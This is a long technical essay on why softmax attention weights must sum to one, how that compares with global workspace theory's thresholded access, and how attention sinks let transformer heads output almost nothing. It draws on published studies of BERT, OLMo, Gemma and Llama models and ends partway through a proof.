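# The sum-to-one constraint and whether attention can select nothing

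## How attention weights are computed, and what a global workspace is

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, uses attention to move information from one part of a text to another. For each position in the text, attention assigns positive weights to the positions it can draw from, and these weights always add up to one. Because of this sum-to-one constraint, a standard transformer can shift weight from one word to another but cannot give every word zero weight.

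Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, describes the mind as many specialised processes that run in parallel and compete to put information into a shared store of limited capacity. This store is the global workspace, and its contents are available to all the processes. Researchers have begun to look for such workspaces in language models and to build them in. Attention seems to provide a similar competition because it divides a fixed total weight among items, but the comparison is awkward when none of the items merits selection.

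### Queries, keys and values

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented the transformer as a system for machine translation. The standard version used 512 numbers for each token.

The attention operation multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the information that attention passes on. These descriptions are only interpretations, since training sets the matrices and nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers.

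To measure how well a query matches a key, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products (this is the dot product) and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. The result is the score, which many papers call a logit. Softmax then turns scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. For scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the weight on token i is

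$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights total one by construction. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so each weight also lies above zero. The output for the query is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, everything fits on one line:

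$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $QK^T$ is a grid of dot products with one row for each query, and softmax works on each row separately.

The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, dot products of 8 or −8 are common, and the exponential of 8 is close to 3,000. Without the scaling, nearly all the weight would fall on one token, and the gradients the network learns from would become tiny. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention did poorly when d was large, so they added the scaling.

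Most language models write from left to right and must not draw on tokens that come later in the text. The usual method is a mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a masked token gets a weight of exactly zero. But the mask depends only on position, and an unmasked token always gets some weight, however poor the match.

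### One query over three tokens

In this example, the query (1, 0, 2, 1) has four entries, so √d = 2. The three visible tokens have the keys (1, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, −1). Each value has only two entries, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Dot product | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
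| C | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |
| Total | | | 11.107 | 1.000 | |

The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (2, 2), or about (0.845, 0.425). Token C's key has a dot product of zero with the query, but C still gets 9 per cent of the weight. Because its value is large, it contributes about a fifth of the first number in the output.

Without the scaling, the scores would have been 4, 2 and 0, and the weights 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Larger gaps between scores concentrate more of the weight on the highest score. The weights depend only on these gaps, so subtracting 2 from every score in the table, which gives 0, −1 and −2, doesn't change them. Programmers therefore subtract the largest score from every score before exponentiating, which, as *Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization* (2026) explains, prevents numerical overflow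 without changing the result.

### Heads and the residual stream

A head is a unit that performs this calculation with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, and each query, key and value had 64 numbers. They used several heads because a single head averages over everything it attends to, whereas several can pick up different kinds of information from different places. Each head computes a separate set of weights at every position, so a layer with eight heads computes 8,000 sets for a text of 1,000 tokens, and each set adds up to one.

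In the original description of the transformer, the model joins the outputs of the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the products. The layer then adds this sum to the vector already at that position, rather than replacing it. They call this running vector the residual stream. At any point in the network, it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far (leaving aside some rescaling steps). Feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own and alternate with the attention layers, add their results to the same stream.

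Suppose the residual stream at the query's position holds (3, 1, 0, 2), and the head's output matrix places its result in the first two slots. The stream then holds (3.845, 1.425, 0, 2). Later layers read from this updated stream, and what the head wrote stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Real streams hold from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to different parts of the stream and hardly interfere with each other.

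When a head has nothing useful to add at a position, its output there should ideally be a vector of zeros. The softmax provides no direct way to produce this, but trained models often come close by placing most of the head's weight on an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that receives weight from many queries regardless of content.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars, a cognitive scientist, proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how conscious mental processes differ from unconscious ones. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes his central thesis that perceptual content becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely, beyond the local processors that handle it.

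The theory's specialised processes each do a narrow job, such as recognising faces or tracking where things are, and they run unconsciously and in parallel. Broadcast makes content in the workspace available to all of them at once. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, compare it to a fire alarm, which has to reach everyone because nobody can know in advance which responders the situation will need.

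Baars and colleagues estimate that a conscious moment holds one to four unrelated items and that a broadcast lasts roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. They also hold that global broadcasts interfere with one another, so only one can occur in that time. They regard the reason such a small capacity evolved as an open problem, and suggest that it may be a biological trade-off for global access.

Because there are many processes and little room in the workspace, contents compete to enter it. Entry is called access. In the standard example of a content failing to gain access, viewers count a basketball team's passes and fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the counting task gives priority to information about the passes, so information about the gorilla may remain outside the workspace.

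Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, later with Lionel Naccache, turned this psychological theory into a hypothesis about the brain, the global neuronal workspace. They proposed that neurons with long-range connections, especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, link the specialised regions and carry the broadcast. Their main addition is ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying, all-or-none response that is supposed to mark access. Mashour and colleagues write that during ignition, the workspace neurons that code for the current content become active together and the rest are inhibited, which keeps other contents out.

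Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, set out the conditions for visual information to become conscious on this model. Neurons in the visual areas must represent the information explicitly. The representation must then be intense and long-lasting enough to pass a threshold and reach a second stage of processing in a network of parietal and prefrontal areas. Finally, signals from the senses and amplification from higher areas must together ignite self-sustaining activity across the brain. When a stimulus fails at the threshold, the workspace neurons may still show a brief flicker of activity, which Dehaene (2026) calls "failed ignition" in his Collège de France lecture *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*

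The two versions differ over anatomy. Baars and colleagues allow a broadcast to start anywhere in the cortex and thalamus, while the neuronal version gives the prefrontal cortex a leading role. Both are theories of access, meaning they explain how information becomes available for report, memory and action. Researchers have long disputed whether there is also subjective experience without access, but we don't need to settle that to ask whether a workspace can be empty.

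### Competition for weight and competition for access

The comparison comes partly from the shared word "attention". Dehaene uses it for the brain's systems for selecting one of many possible contents, and he describes a pyramid of such selections, the last of which controls entry to the workspace. The shared word is weak evidence, and the arithmetic of softmax gives a better reason for the comparison. If token C's score in the example rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. Token A loses more than a third of its weight although its own score has not changed. Machine-learning papers also call this competition. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) treats it as the feature missing from linear attention, a cheaper variant without the softmax over tokens, and proposes to restore it with a softmax over heads.

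Attention only partly resembles a global workspace, because softmax usually spreads its weight over several tokens, while ignition is supposed to be exclusive. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) contrasts the soft attention of practical models with hard attention, a stricter form that theorists study. In one version of hard attention, all the weight goes to the single best match, which is closer to a workspace with one winner. But a transformer layer runs thousands of these competitions at once, one for each head and position, and their results do not have to pass through a common store.

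For this reason, using softmax does not by itself make a transformer a global workspace. *Associative Transformer* (2023) compares attention architectures on stricter criteria, including whether they write information to and read it from a shared workspace, and whether a limited-capacity bottleneck regulates the flow. A known objection to treating transformers as workspaces is that they lack attentional competition over such a bottleneck. Gurnee and colleagues recently reported workspace-like behaviour inside a trained model, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats their work as only a partial answer to this objection.

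Even if a model did have a bottleneck, attention would still differ from a global workspace. The workspace theories contain a threshold as well as a competition. *Mind the gap*, a paper on computational creativity, reads even Baars's original theory as requiring information to cross a notional threshold of importance before it can enter. Softmax compares the tokens only with each other, not with an outside standard, so three equally useless tokens get a third of the weight each, just as three equally useful ones would.

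In the blog post *Attention Is Off By One*, Miller (2023) calls the sum-to-one constraint a plain mistake and proposes a small change to the formula. Miller argues that softmax is suited to choosing among alternatives, but that a head that only adds information to the residual stream should be able to add nothing. Whether the constraint is a mistake depends partly on what trained heads can do within it. A global workspace may seldom be empty despite its ignition threshold, because in simulations of the neuronal model ignition can also arise spontaneously, without a stimulus. Can attention select nothing when its weights must sum to one? And must a system that works like a global workspace be able to deny access to every content at once, or is it enough that any particular content can be denied access?

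## What the sum-to-one constraint rules out and what it leaves open

Because softmax weights depend only on the gaps between scores, three tokens that all score −10 get a third of the weight each, and so do three tokens that all score 5. But the head's output also depends on the values, so a head can distribute its full weight and still add nothing to the residual stream.

### Only the gaps between scores matter

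Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = a_i$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, a property called shift invariance. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves the converse, that two lists of scores produce the same weights only if they differ by a constant. The ratio of any two weights is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the weights determine all the differences. Softmax discards only the overall level of the scores, which is the information a threshold would need.

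A model therefore can't quieten a head by lowering all its scores. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that weights that must sum to one cannot all shrink together, even where no token deserves much attention. Miller gives 1/k as the limit of each weight when the scores of k tokens all fall towards minus infinity. That is right if the scores fall together, but if one falls more slowly than the rest, its weight tends to one. The weights sum to one in both cases. Setting every score to exactly minus infinity makes the formula divide zero by zero. Shrinking the query doesn't work either, because a query of zeros gives every token a score of 0 and so an equal weight.

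Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested a consequence of shift invariance. Many transformers compute a key by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix and then adding a learned vector, the key bias. This bias looks like a natural place to store a threshold, since training could use it to push all of a head's scores down. But its dot product with the query is the same for every token, so it drops out of the softmax. They replaced the key biases in a trained language model, RoBERTa-large, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative stayed at 96.4 per cent. Randomising the query biases instead reduced accuracy to 70.1 per cent, and randomising the value biases reduced it to 49.1 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve. (Many newer models rotate each key by an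 amount that depends on its position. If the model adds the bias before the rotation, its contribution varies from token to token and no longer cancels. Shift invariance itself still holds.)

The weight on a token is also a poor measure of how well that token matches the query. A token with a score of 5 gets 60 per cent of the weight if 99 other tokens score 0, but only 1.5 per cent if 9,999 others do. In *Screening Is Enough*, Nakanishi (2026) calls relevance absolute when it lies on a fixed, bounded scale, does not depend on the competing keys or the length of the text, needs no adjustment for length, and can be zero for every key at once. Softmax weights are bounded, but they depend on the competing keys and can never all be zero.

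### The output is an average of the values

Because the weights are positive and sum to one, a head's output is a weighted average of the values. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull. For three points not on a line, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, describe the hull as a cage because no choice of scores can move the output outside it.

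Suppose the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with weights a, b and c. The output is (a + c, b + c). Its two numbers add up to a + b + 2c, which equals 1 + c because the weights sum to 1, so their total is at least 1. The shortest vector with that property is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is about 0.707, so no scores can bring the output closer to zero. Softmax can only approach this minimum, because reaching it would require c to be zero, but scores of 0, 0 and −5 already give a length of 0.709.

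Adding a fourth token with the value (0, 0) makes the hull a square with one corner at zero. The output approaches that corner as the fourth token's weight approaches one. If the fourth token has a score of 5 and the other three have scores of 0, it gets 98 per cent of the weight and the output has a length of about 0.019.

The output can still be zero if zero lies in the hull of the values, even when none of the values is zero. Zero lies outside the hull when all the values point at least partly in one common direction, as the first three did along (1, 1). But the values (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel when weighted equally. Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026) overlook such cancellation in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* when they write that no scores can drive a head's output to zero unless the relevant values are themselves zero.

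Some models also add a learned bias to every value. Because the weights sum to one, the head's output always includes the full bias, as Namazifar and colleagues show. The bias therefore shifts the whole convex hull of the values by a fixed amount, which can make the hull include zero or exclude it.

A head can output zero only if zero is in the hull and some query produces the right weights. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that a head can reach every point of the hull if its queries can produce every pattern of weights. A query of 64 numbers can vary the scores in at most 64 independent ways. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so producing every pattern over n tokens requires only n − 1 independent ways, and the condition cannot hold for more than 65 tokens. With more tokens, the head's output still lies in the hull, but some points may be unreachable.

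### Zero weights, zero output and no later effect

"Attending to nothing" can mean that a query gives zero weight to every token, that the head's output at that position is zero, or that this output has no effect on later computation. Each condition implies the next, but neither implication works in reverse. Standard softmax rules out only the first, because its weights must sum to one.

Papers on the constraint often treat these claims as one. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes that a head outputs something even when nothing is relevant, because its weights sum to one. But Wang also describes how trained models avoid this by placing the unwanted weight on an attention sink and learning to make the sink's value small. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) attributes such sinks partly to the lack of a null option. Miller's change to the formula, softmax-plus-one,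 would supply that option.

Producing zero output for one particular text is easier than producing it whenever a task requires it. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, analysed a task of the second kind. Each text starts with a marker that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker. Everywhere else, it must output zero.

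Ran-Milo proves that a model with a single softmax layer can bring its error close to zero only if it places nearly all the weight on the starting marker at every position except the trigger. The argument begins with very short texts, where there are few values to cancel each other out. At the first position, the marker can attend only to itself, so its value must be close to zero. If the second token keeps much weight on itself, its value must be close to zero too. But a head that shrinks the values of ordinary tokens cannot output their average when the trigger arrives. The result for models with several layers is weaker and guarantees this concentration only in some layer and at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs an attention rule without the sum-to-one constraint that solves the task and puts no weight on the marker. The constraint therefore allows a model to output zero when needed,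 but in this task the softmax model has to reserve a token to do so.

A head that outputs zero can still affect later computation, because the zero can carry information. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that marks the first position of a text this way. The values alternate between 1 and −1, and each position gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. The output is 1 at the first position, 0 at the second, 1/3 at the third, 0 at the fourth, and so on. A feed-forward layer then turns the 1 into a marker and everything up to 1/3 into 0. The head adds nothing at the second position, so deleting its output there would make no difference. But the construction depends on that output being 0, since an output of 1 would mark the second position as the first.

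A head can write something that has no later effect. Many transformers apply layer normalisation, a rescaling step, each time a layer reads the residual stream. In its original form, layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so if a head adds the same number to every entry, the subtraction removes it.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested for a later effect by changing what heads write in trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. When a sink's value was already small, setting it to zero had little effect on the final representations of the patches, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them.

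### Uniform attention, cancelling values and the first token

Attention that gives every token equal weight still outputs the average of all the values, even though it may seem to select nothing. In Ran-Milo's task, the trigger requires equal weights on the content tokens. If the values are independent and have a mean of zero, their average shrinks as the text gets longer. Richter and Wattenhofer note that attention behaves much like this before training, when the scores are close to 0, and that the spread of the average falls with the square root of the number of tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, it is a hundredth of the spread of a single value. But averaging does not shrink any component that all the values share, such as a value bias.

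Cancellation can produce an exact zero, but small changes in the scores can disrupt it. The values (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel when their scores are equal, but a gap of 0.2 between the scores changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, and the output to (0.1, 0). Cancellation also becomes harder as the weight concentrates. If one token has 95 per cent of the weight and no value is longer than 1, the other tokens can cancel a contribution of at most 0.05, so zero output requires the main token's value to be no longer than about 0.053. Fesser and colleagues derive a general bound of this kind. They also trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and copy the others. In all the runs they tested, the head learned a token with a value near zero instead of a spread of cancelling values.

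The first token under a causal mask, which hides later tokens, is the most constrained case. It can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one, whatever its score, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Attention therefore brings it no information from other tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) concludes that attention never updates the first token, but this is true only in that sense, because each head still multiplies the token's own value by its output matrix and adds the result to the stream. This result is zero only if the value is zero or the output matrix maps it to zero. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's values were much smaller than those of other tokens, though not exactly zero.

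### Sparse and hard selection

Some alternatives to softmax, such as entmax, can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The version of entmax that Nakanishi tested halves each score, subtracts a cut-off, replaces any negative result with zero and squares what is left. Hard attention gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. If several tokens tie, one form splits the weight equally among them and another gives it all to the leftmost. Here are the weights these rules produce for the scores in the earlier worked example and for three equally poor matches.

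| Rule | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores −10, −10, −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Entmax | 0.831, 0.169, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Hard attention, ties split | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Hard attention, leftmost | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Entmax sets its cut-off so that the weights sum to one. When all the scores fall, the cut-off falls with them, so at least one key always stays above it. Nakanishi distinguishes exact rejection, in which a single key gets zero relevance because of its content, from empty selection, in which every key gets zero. Entmax allows exact rejection but not empty selection. No rule whose weights always sum to one allows empty selection, however sparse the rule is, because the weights can't all be zero.

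### From one head to the whole layer

These results concern one query in one head, but a transformer layer runs many heads at each position and adds their outputs. If a layer's two heads output (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the layer adds nothing, although neither head's output is zero. And when one head's output is zero, the other heads' outputs may still be large.

Miller argues that having many heads makes the constraint more of a problem, because a specialised head is more likely than a general-purpose one to have nothing to add. But several heads can also compute things that one head can't. Richter and Wattenhofer prove that no weighted average can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, whereas a network with several heads and layers can. So whether a whole system needs a way to select nothing is a different question from whether one softmax can give zero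 weight to everything.

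## Attention sinks as a way for a head to do nothing

Attention sinks let a head output almost nothing even though its weights sum to one. Researchers described this pattern first for the separator token of an early language model and later for the first token of a text.

### From the separator token to the first token

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the 144 heads of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each, including two separator tokens that mark the ends of paragraphs. If attention had been spread equally, the separators would have received about 1/64 of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

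Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator works as a no-op, the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. Their evidence includes a head that links direct objects to their verbs. Ignoring special tokens, a direct object in this head attends most strongly to the right verb 86.8 per cent of the time. Words that are not nouns can't be direct objects, and in this head they attend mostly to a separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separators were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because the separators put more than 90 per cent of their own weight on themselves and each other, and so took in little of the passage.

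They checked this idea with gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradients for the weights on them become very small. This only partly supports the no-op reading, because the gradient is computed as if each weight could change alone, whereas a softmax can lower the weight on the separator only by raising it on other tokens.

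*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vig and Belinkov saw the same pattern in 2019 and called it "null attention". The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who studied how to run language models on very long streams of text. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. To limit storage, it can keep only those in a sliding window of recent tokens and discard the oldest. As Ran-Milo recounts, Xiao and colleagues found that discarding the sink tokens ruined the model's performance, while keeping them allowed stable output on texts far longer than those used in training.

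The arithmetic of softmax may explain this. Suppose the first token has 99 per cent of a head's weight. If the model discards that token, the remaining weights must again sum to one, so each grows a hundredfold. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full weighted average of the other tokens' ordinary values.

Sinks also occur outside text models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes them in vision transformers, where they tend to be patches of plain background, and in models that combine text and images.

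### How a sink switches a head off

A sink needs a value vector close to zero, so that placing weight on it adds little to the head's output. It also needs a key that matches most queries, so that when no other token matches well, the sink takes nearly all the weight and the head is off. To switch the head on, the query must give some other token a higher score than the sink, either by raising that token's score or by lowering the sink's.

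Gu and colleagues traced the sink's high score to the direction of its key. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key is unusually short, which should keep its scores small, but it points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, and the large cosine outweighs the short length.

Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a key bias that stores extra attention. A sink raises only its own score, so it changes the attention weights, whereas an ordinary key bias shifts every score equally and cancels in the softmax. The sink can therefore give the head something like the threshold that softmax lacks. Suppose the sink's score is always 5. If three other tokens also score 5, they each get a quarter of the weight, or 75 per cent in total. If all three score −10, they share less than a millionth of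 the weight. Without the sink, they would get a third each in both cases.

The sink's score works as a threshold only if it stays about the same from one query to the next. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that it does in one layer of OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short text. These tokens' scores for the sink varied much less than their scores for other tokens.

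### How training produces a sink

These sinks develop on their own as the model learns to predict text. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They also found sinks in a model with only 14 million parameters, and when the input was random tokens. Sinks did not appear when the training data were so limited that the model overfitted. Further training to follow instructions had little effect on the sinks.

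Guo and colleagues used a simpler task to study how a sink forms. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single head to predict strings of characters, each beginning with a start marker. The next character usually depends only on the current one, but after a trigger character (t, e or a space), it is a copy of the character before the trigger. The feed-forward layer learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. Setting the head's output to zero broke the copying but made ordinary prediction no worse. At ordinary characters, the head placed its weight on the start marker, which had the smallest value vector in the text.

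Guo and colleagues explain this result by mutual reinforcement. At an ordinary character, the feed-forward layer already predicts well, and most values that the head could add would make the prediction worse. Training therefore moves attention weight towards the token whose value does the least harm. Because that token then dominates the head's output, training also shrinks its value, and the smaller value attracts more weight. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that the marker's score keeps rising with the logarithm of training time, as long as its value is small and harmless.

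The same development appears in saved versions of OLMo from different stages of training. OLMo has no start marker, so the first ordinary token became a sink, along with the full stop. In one layer, the sinks' share of the attention weight rose quickly to between 90 and 100 per cent, and their values became much smaller than those of other tokens. These measurements come from a single short prompt about summer and winter.

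The simplified model also has equally good solutions without a sink, in which the marker has only a modest weight and its value cancels the other tokens' contributions. But this exact cancellation depends on the proof's assumption that each character occurs a fixed number of times. In real texts the mix of tokens varies, and one fixed value can't cancel every mixture.

### The score lead a sink needs

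Guo and colleagues' simplified model gives a formula for the sink's weight. If the sink's score is higher by α than the scores of M other tokens, which are all equal, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

For the sink to get 99 per cent of the weight, $e^{\alpha}$ must equal $99M$, so its lead $\alpha$ over the $M$ other tokens must be $\ln(99M)$. That is about 5.7 for three other tokens and about 11.5 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $M$ adds about 2.3 to the lead.

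| Other tokens | Lead needed for 99 per cent | Sink's weight with a lead of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | over 99.99 per cent |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 99 per cent |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 91 per cent |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 50 per cent |

With the random queries and keys assumed in scaling by √d, scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a lead of 11.5 over the average would almost never occur by chance. Training has to produce it, which in a head with 128 numbers per key means making the sink's dot product about 130 higher than the other tokens' before scaling.

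A strong sink also makes the head harder to switch on. Suppose the sink has a score of 11.5 and about 1,000 other tokens have scores of 0. A matching token that also scores 11.5 gets only half of the weight, and it needs a score of about 16.1 to get 99 per cent. Alternatively, the query can give the sink a low score when the head should be active. Guo and colleagues build this into their simplified model, in which a trigger's query gives the marker a score of zero.

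The last column of the table shows that a fixed lead becomes less effective as the text grows. Barbero and colleagues expect this limit to apply to the heads they describe, which would lose their sharp focus in long enough texts. Gu and colleagues found a related trend in GPT2-XL and two LLaMA models, where the share of heads that counted as having a sink tended to fall with longer texts, especially under a strict definition.

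### Very large activations

In many models, the residual stream at a sink contains a few numbers, called massive activations, that are far larger than any elsewhere. According to Gu and colleagues, Cancedda traced them in LLaMA2 to early feed-forward layers, which greatly enlarge the first token's vector.

The first token's vector is large, yet the value computed from it is small. Layer normalisation usually rescales the vector before a head uses it. A few enormous entries then dominate the rescaled vector, so it is almost the same whatever the first token is. Since the key and the value come from different matrices, one matrix can turn this nearly constant vector into a key that most queries match, while the other turns it into a value close to zero.

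Guo and colleagues tested the connection between large activations and the sink in a small transformer with several layers, trained on the copying task. When they removed the first layer's contribution, the marker's residual stream was no longer unusually large, and the marker's score and value in the next attention layer returned to normal. In that model, the large activations helped produce the sink.

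But sinks can also form without massive activations, as one did in the one-layer model. Training a three-layer model with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm than the usual Adam, removed the massive activations but left the sinks. Ran-Milo also cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, who suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation and found that sinks persisted. Massive activations therefore seem to be one way to build a sink, but not a requirement.

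Engineers compress models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, and a few extreme numbers make this harder to do accurately. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed modified forms of attention partly to avoid these extreme numbers.

### A head for apostrophes and a head for code

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, that seems to respond to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head concentrates its weight on that token, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. Among the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value and the start marker the smallest. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement in a program, with the no-op as the default. Because the head is in the first layer, no earlier layer can have changed the marker's representation, so the properties the head relies on must come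 from the marker's learned vector.

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub, where it spreads its weight over various tokens, and dormant on prose from Wikipedia, where it concentrates its weight on the first token. When they set the head's output to zero, the model became much worse at predicting code, but its performance on prose hardly changed.

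This intervention is stronger evidence of a no-op than the attention pattern and small value of Gemma's apostrophe head, because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. But it tests only one head, which Guo and colleagues chose because its behaviour was easy to interpret. They report that many other heads in the model also depend on context, often in less obvious ways. Some sinks in vision models carry information about the image, so not every sink is empty.

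### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues suggest why it might be useful for so many heads to do nothing. Attention mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing can make their vectors too similar to tell apart. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all the vectors approach their average. This happens quickly in simplified transformers without residual connections and nonlinear steps. A milder form, representational collapse, can occur in more realistic models. If a text ends with the same token twice, the final vectors at the last two positions become nearly identical as the text grows. A head that attends to a sink adds little to the current token's vector, which slows the mixing.

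They support this with a bound on how much a small change to one token can affect the final vector of another. The change travels along paths through the layers, passing from token to token by attention or staying in place through the residual stream. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path, then adds up the results for all the paths. If a sink takes 99 per cent of the weight in every head, 1 per cent is left for the other tokens. If this cuts each of their weights to a hundredth of what it was, a path with three steps between ordinary tokens contributes a millionth as much to the bound.

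Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because the bound grows with the number of layers and heads and the length of the text. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the actual effect may not grow with it. The derivation also ignores how changing a token alters the attention weights.

The researchers tested the prediction about length by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, divided into pieces of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with 128-token pieces and became much more common with longer ones, though the models reached similar accuracy. To test the prediction about size, they compared three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the start marker more than 80 per cent of their weight on average.

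| Model | Heads | Share with a strong sink | Number without a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46 per cent | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73 per cent | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78 per cent | about 3,500 |

The share of heads with a strong sink rises with model size, as predicted, but the number of heads without one rises too, more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest. Specialisation could also explain these figures. If larger models have more heads with narrow functions, more heads will have nothing to add at any given position, whether or not mixing is a danger.

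Barbero and colleagues also tested mixing directly in Gemma 7B. They changed one word in a sentence, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, as their account predicts, but removing the marker may also disturb the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, which always saw the marker first during training, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 91 per cent to almost zero and sharply raised the prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. Gemma may therefore not have been working properly when they measured the spread without the marker.

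When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a start-of-sequence marker, 65 per cent of the heads still formed a sink on whatever token came first. The first position is a convenient place for a sink because every later token can attend to it.

### A task that softmax can't solve without a sink

Over-mixing would explain why sinks are useful, and mutual reinforcement would explain how they form, but neither shows that a model needs them. Ran-Milo's theorems address whether a model needs sinks for the trigger task, which is modelled on the heads in Gemma and Llama. In this task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

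Ran-Milo judges a model by its worst error on any text at any position. The theorem for a single softmax layer applies to any share of the attention weight below 100 per cent and any probability below one. If the error is small enough, then with at least that probability the marker gets at least that share at every position except the trigger.

The proof shows by contradiction that if the worst error is some small number η, the marker must get nearly all the weight.

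1. The marker's value, after the output matrix, has a length of at most η, because it is the whole output at the first position.
2. If the second token is an ordinary token x, the weight on x times the length of its value is at most 2η. If x has a tenth of the weight, its value can be no longer than 20η.
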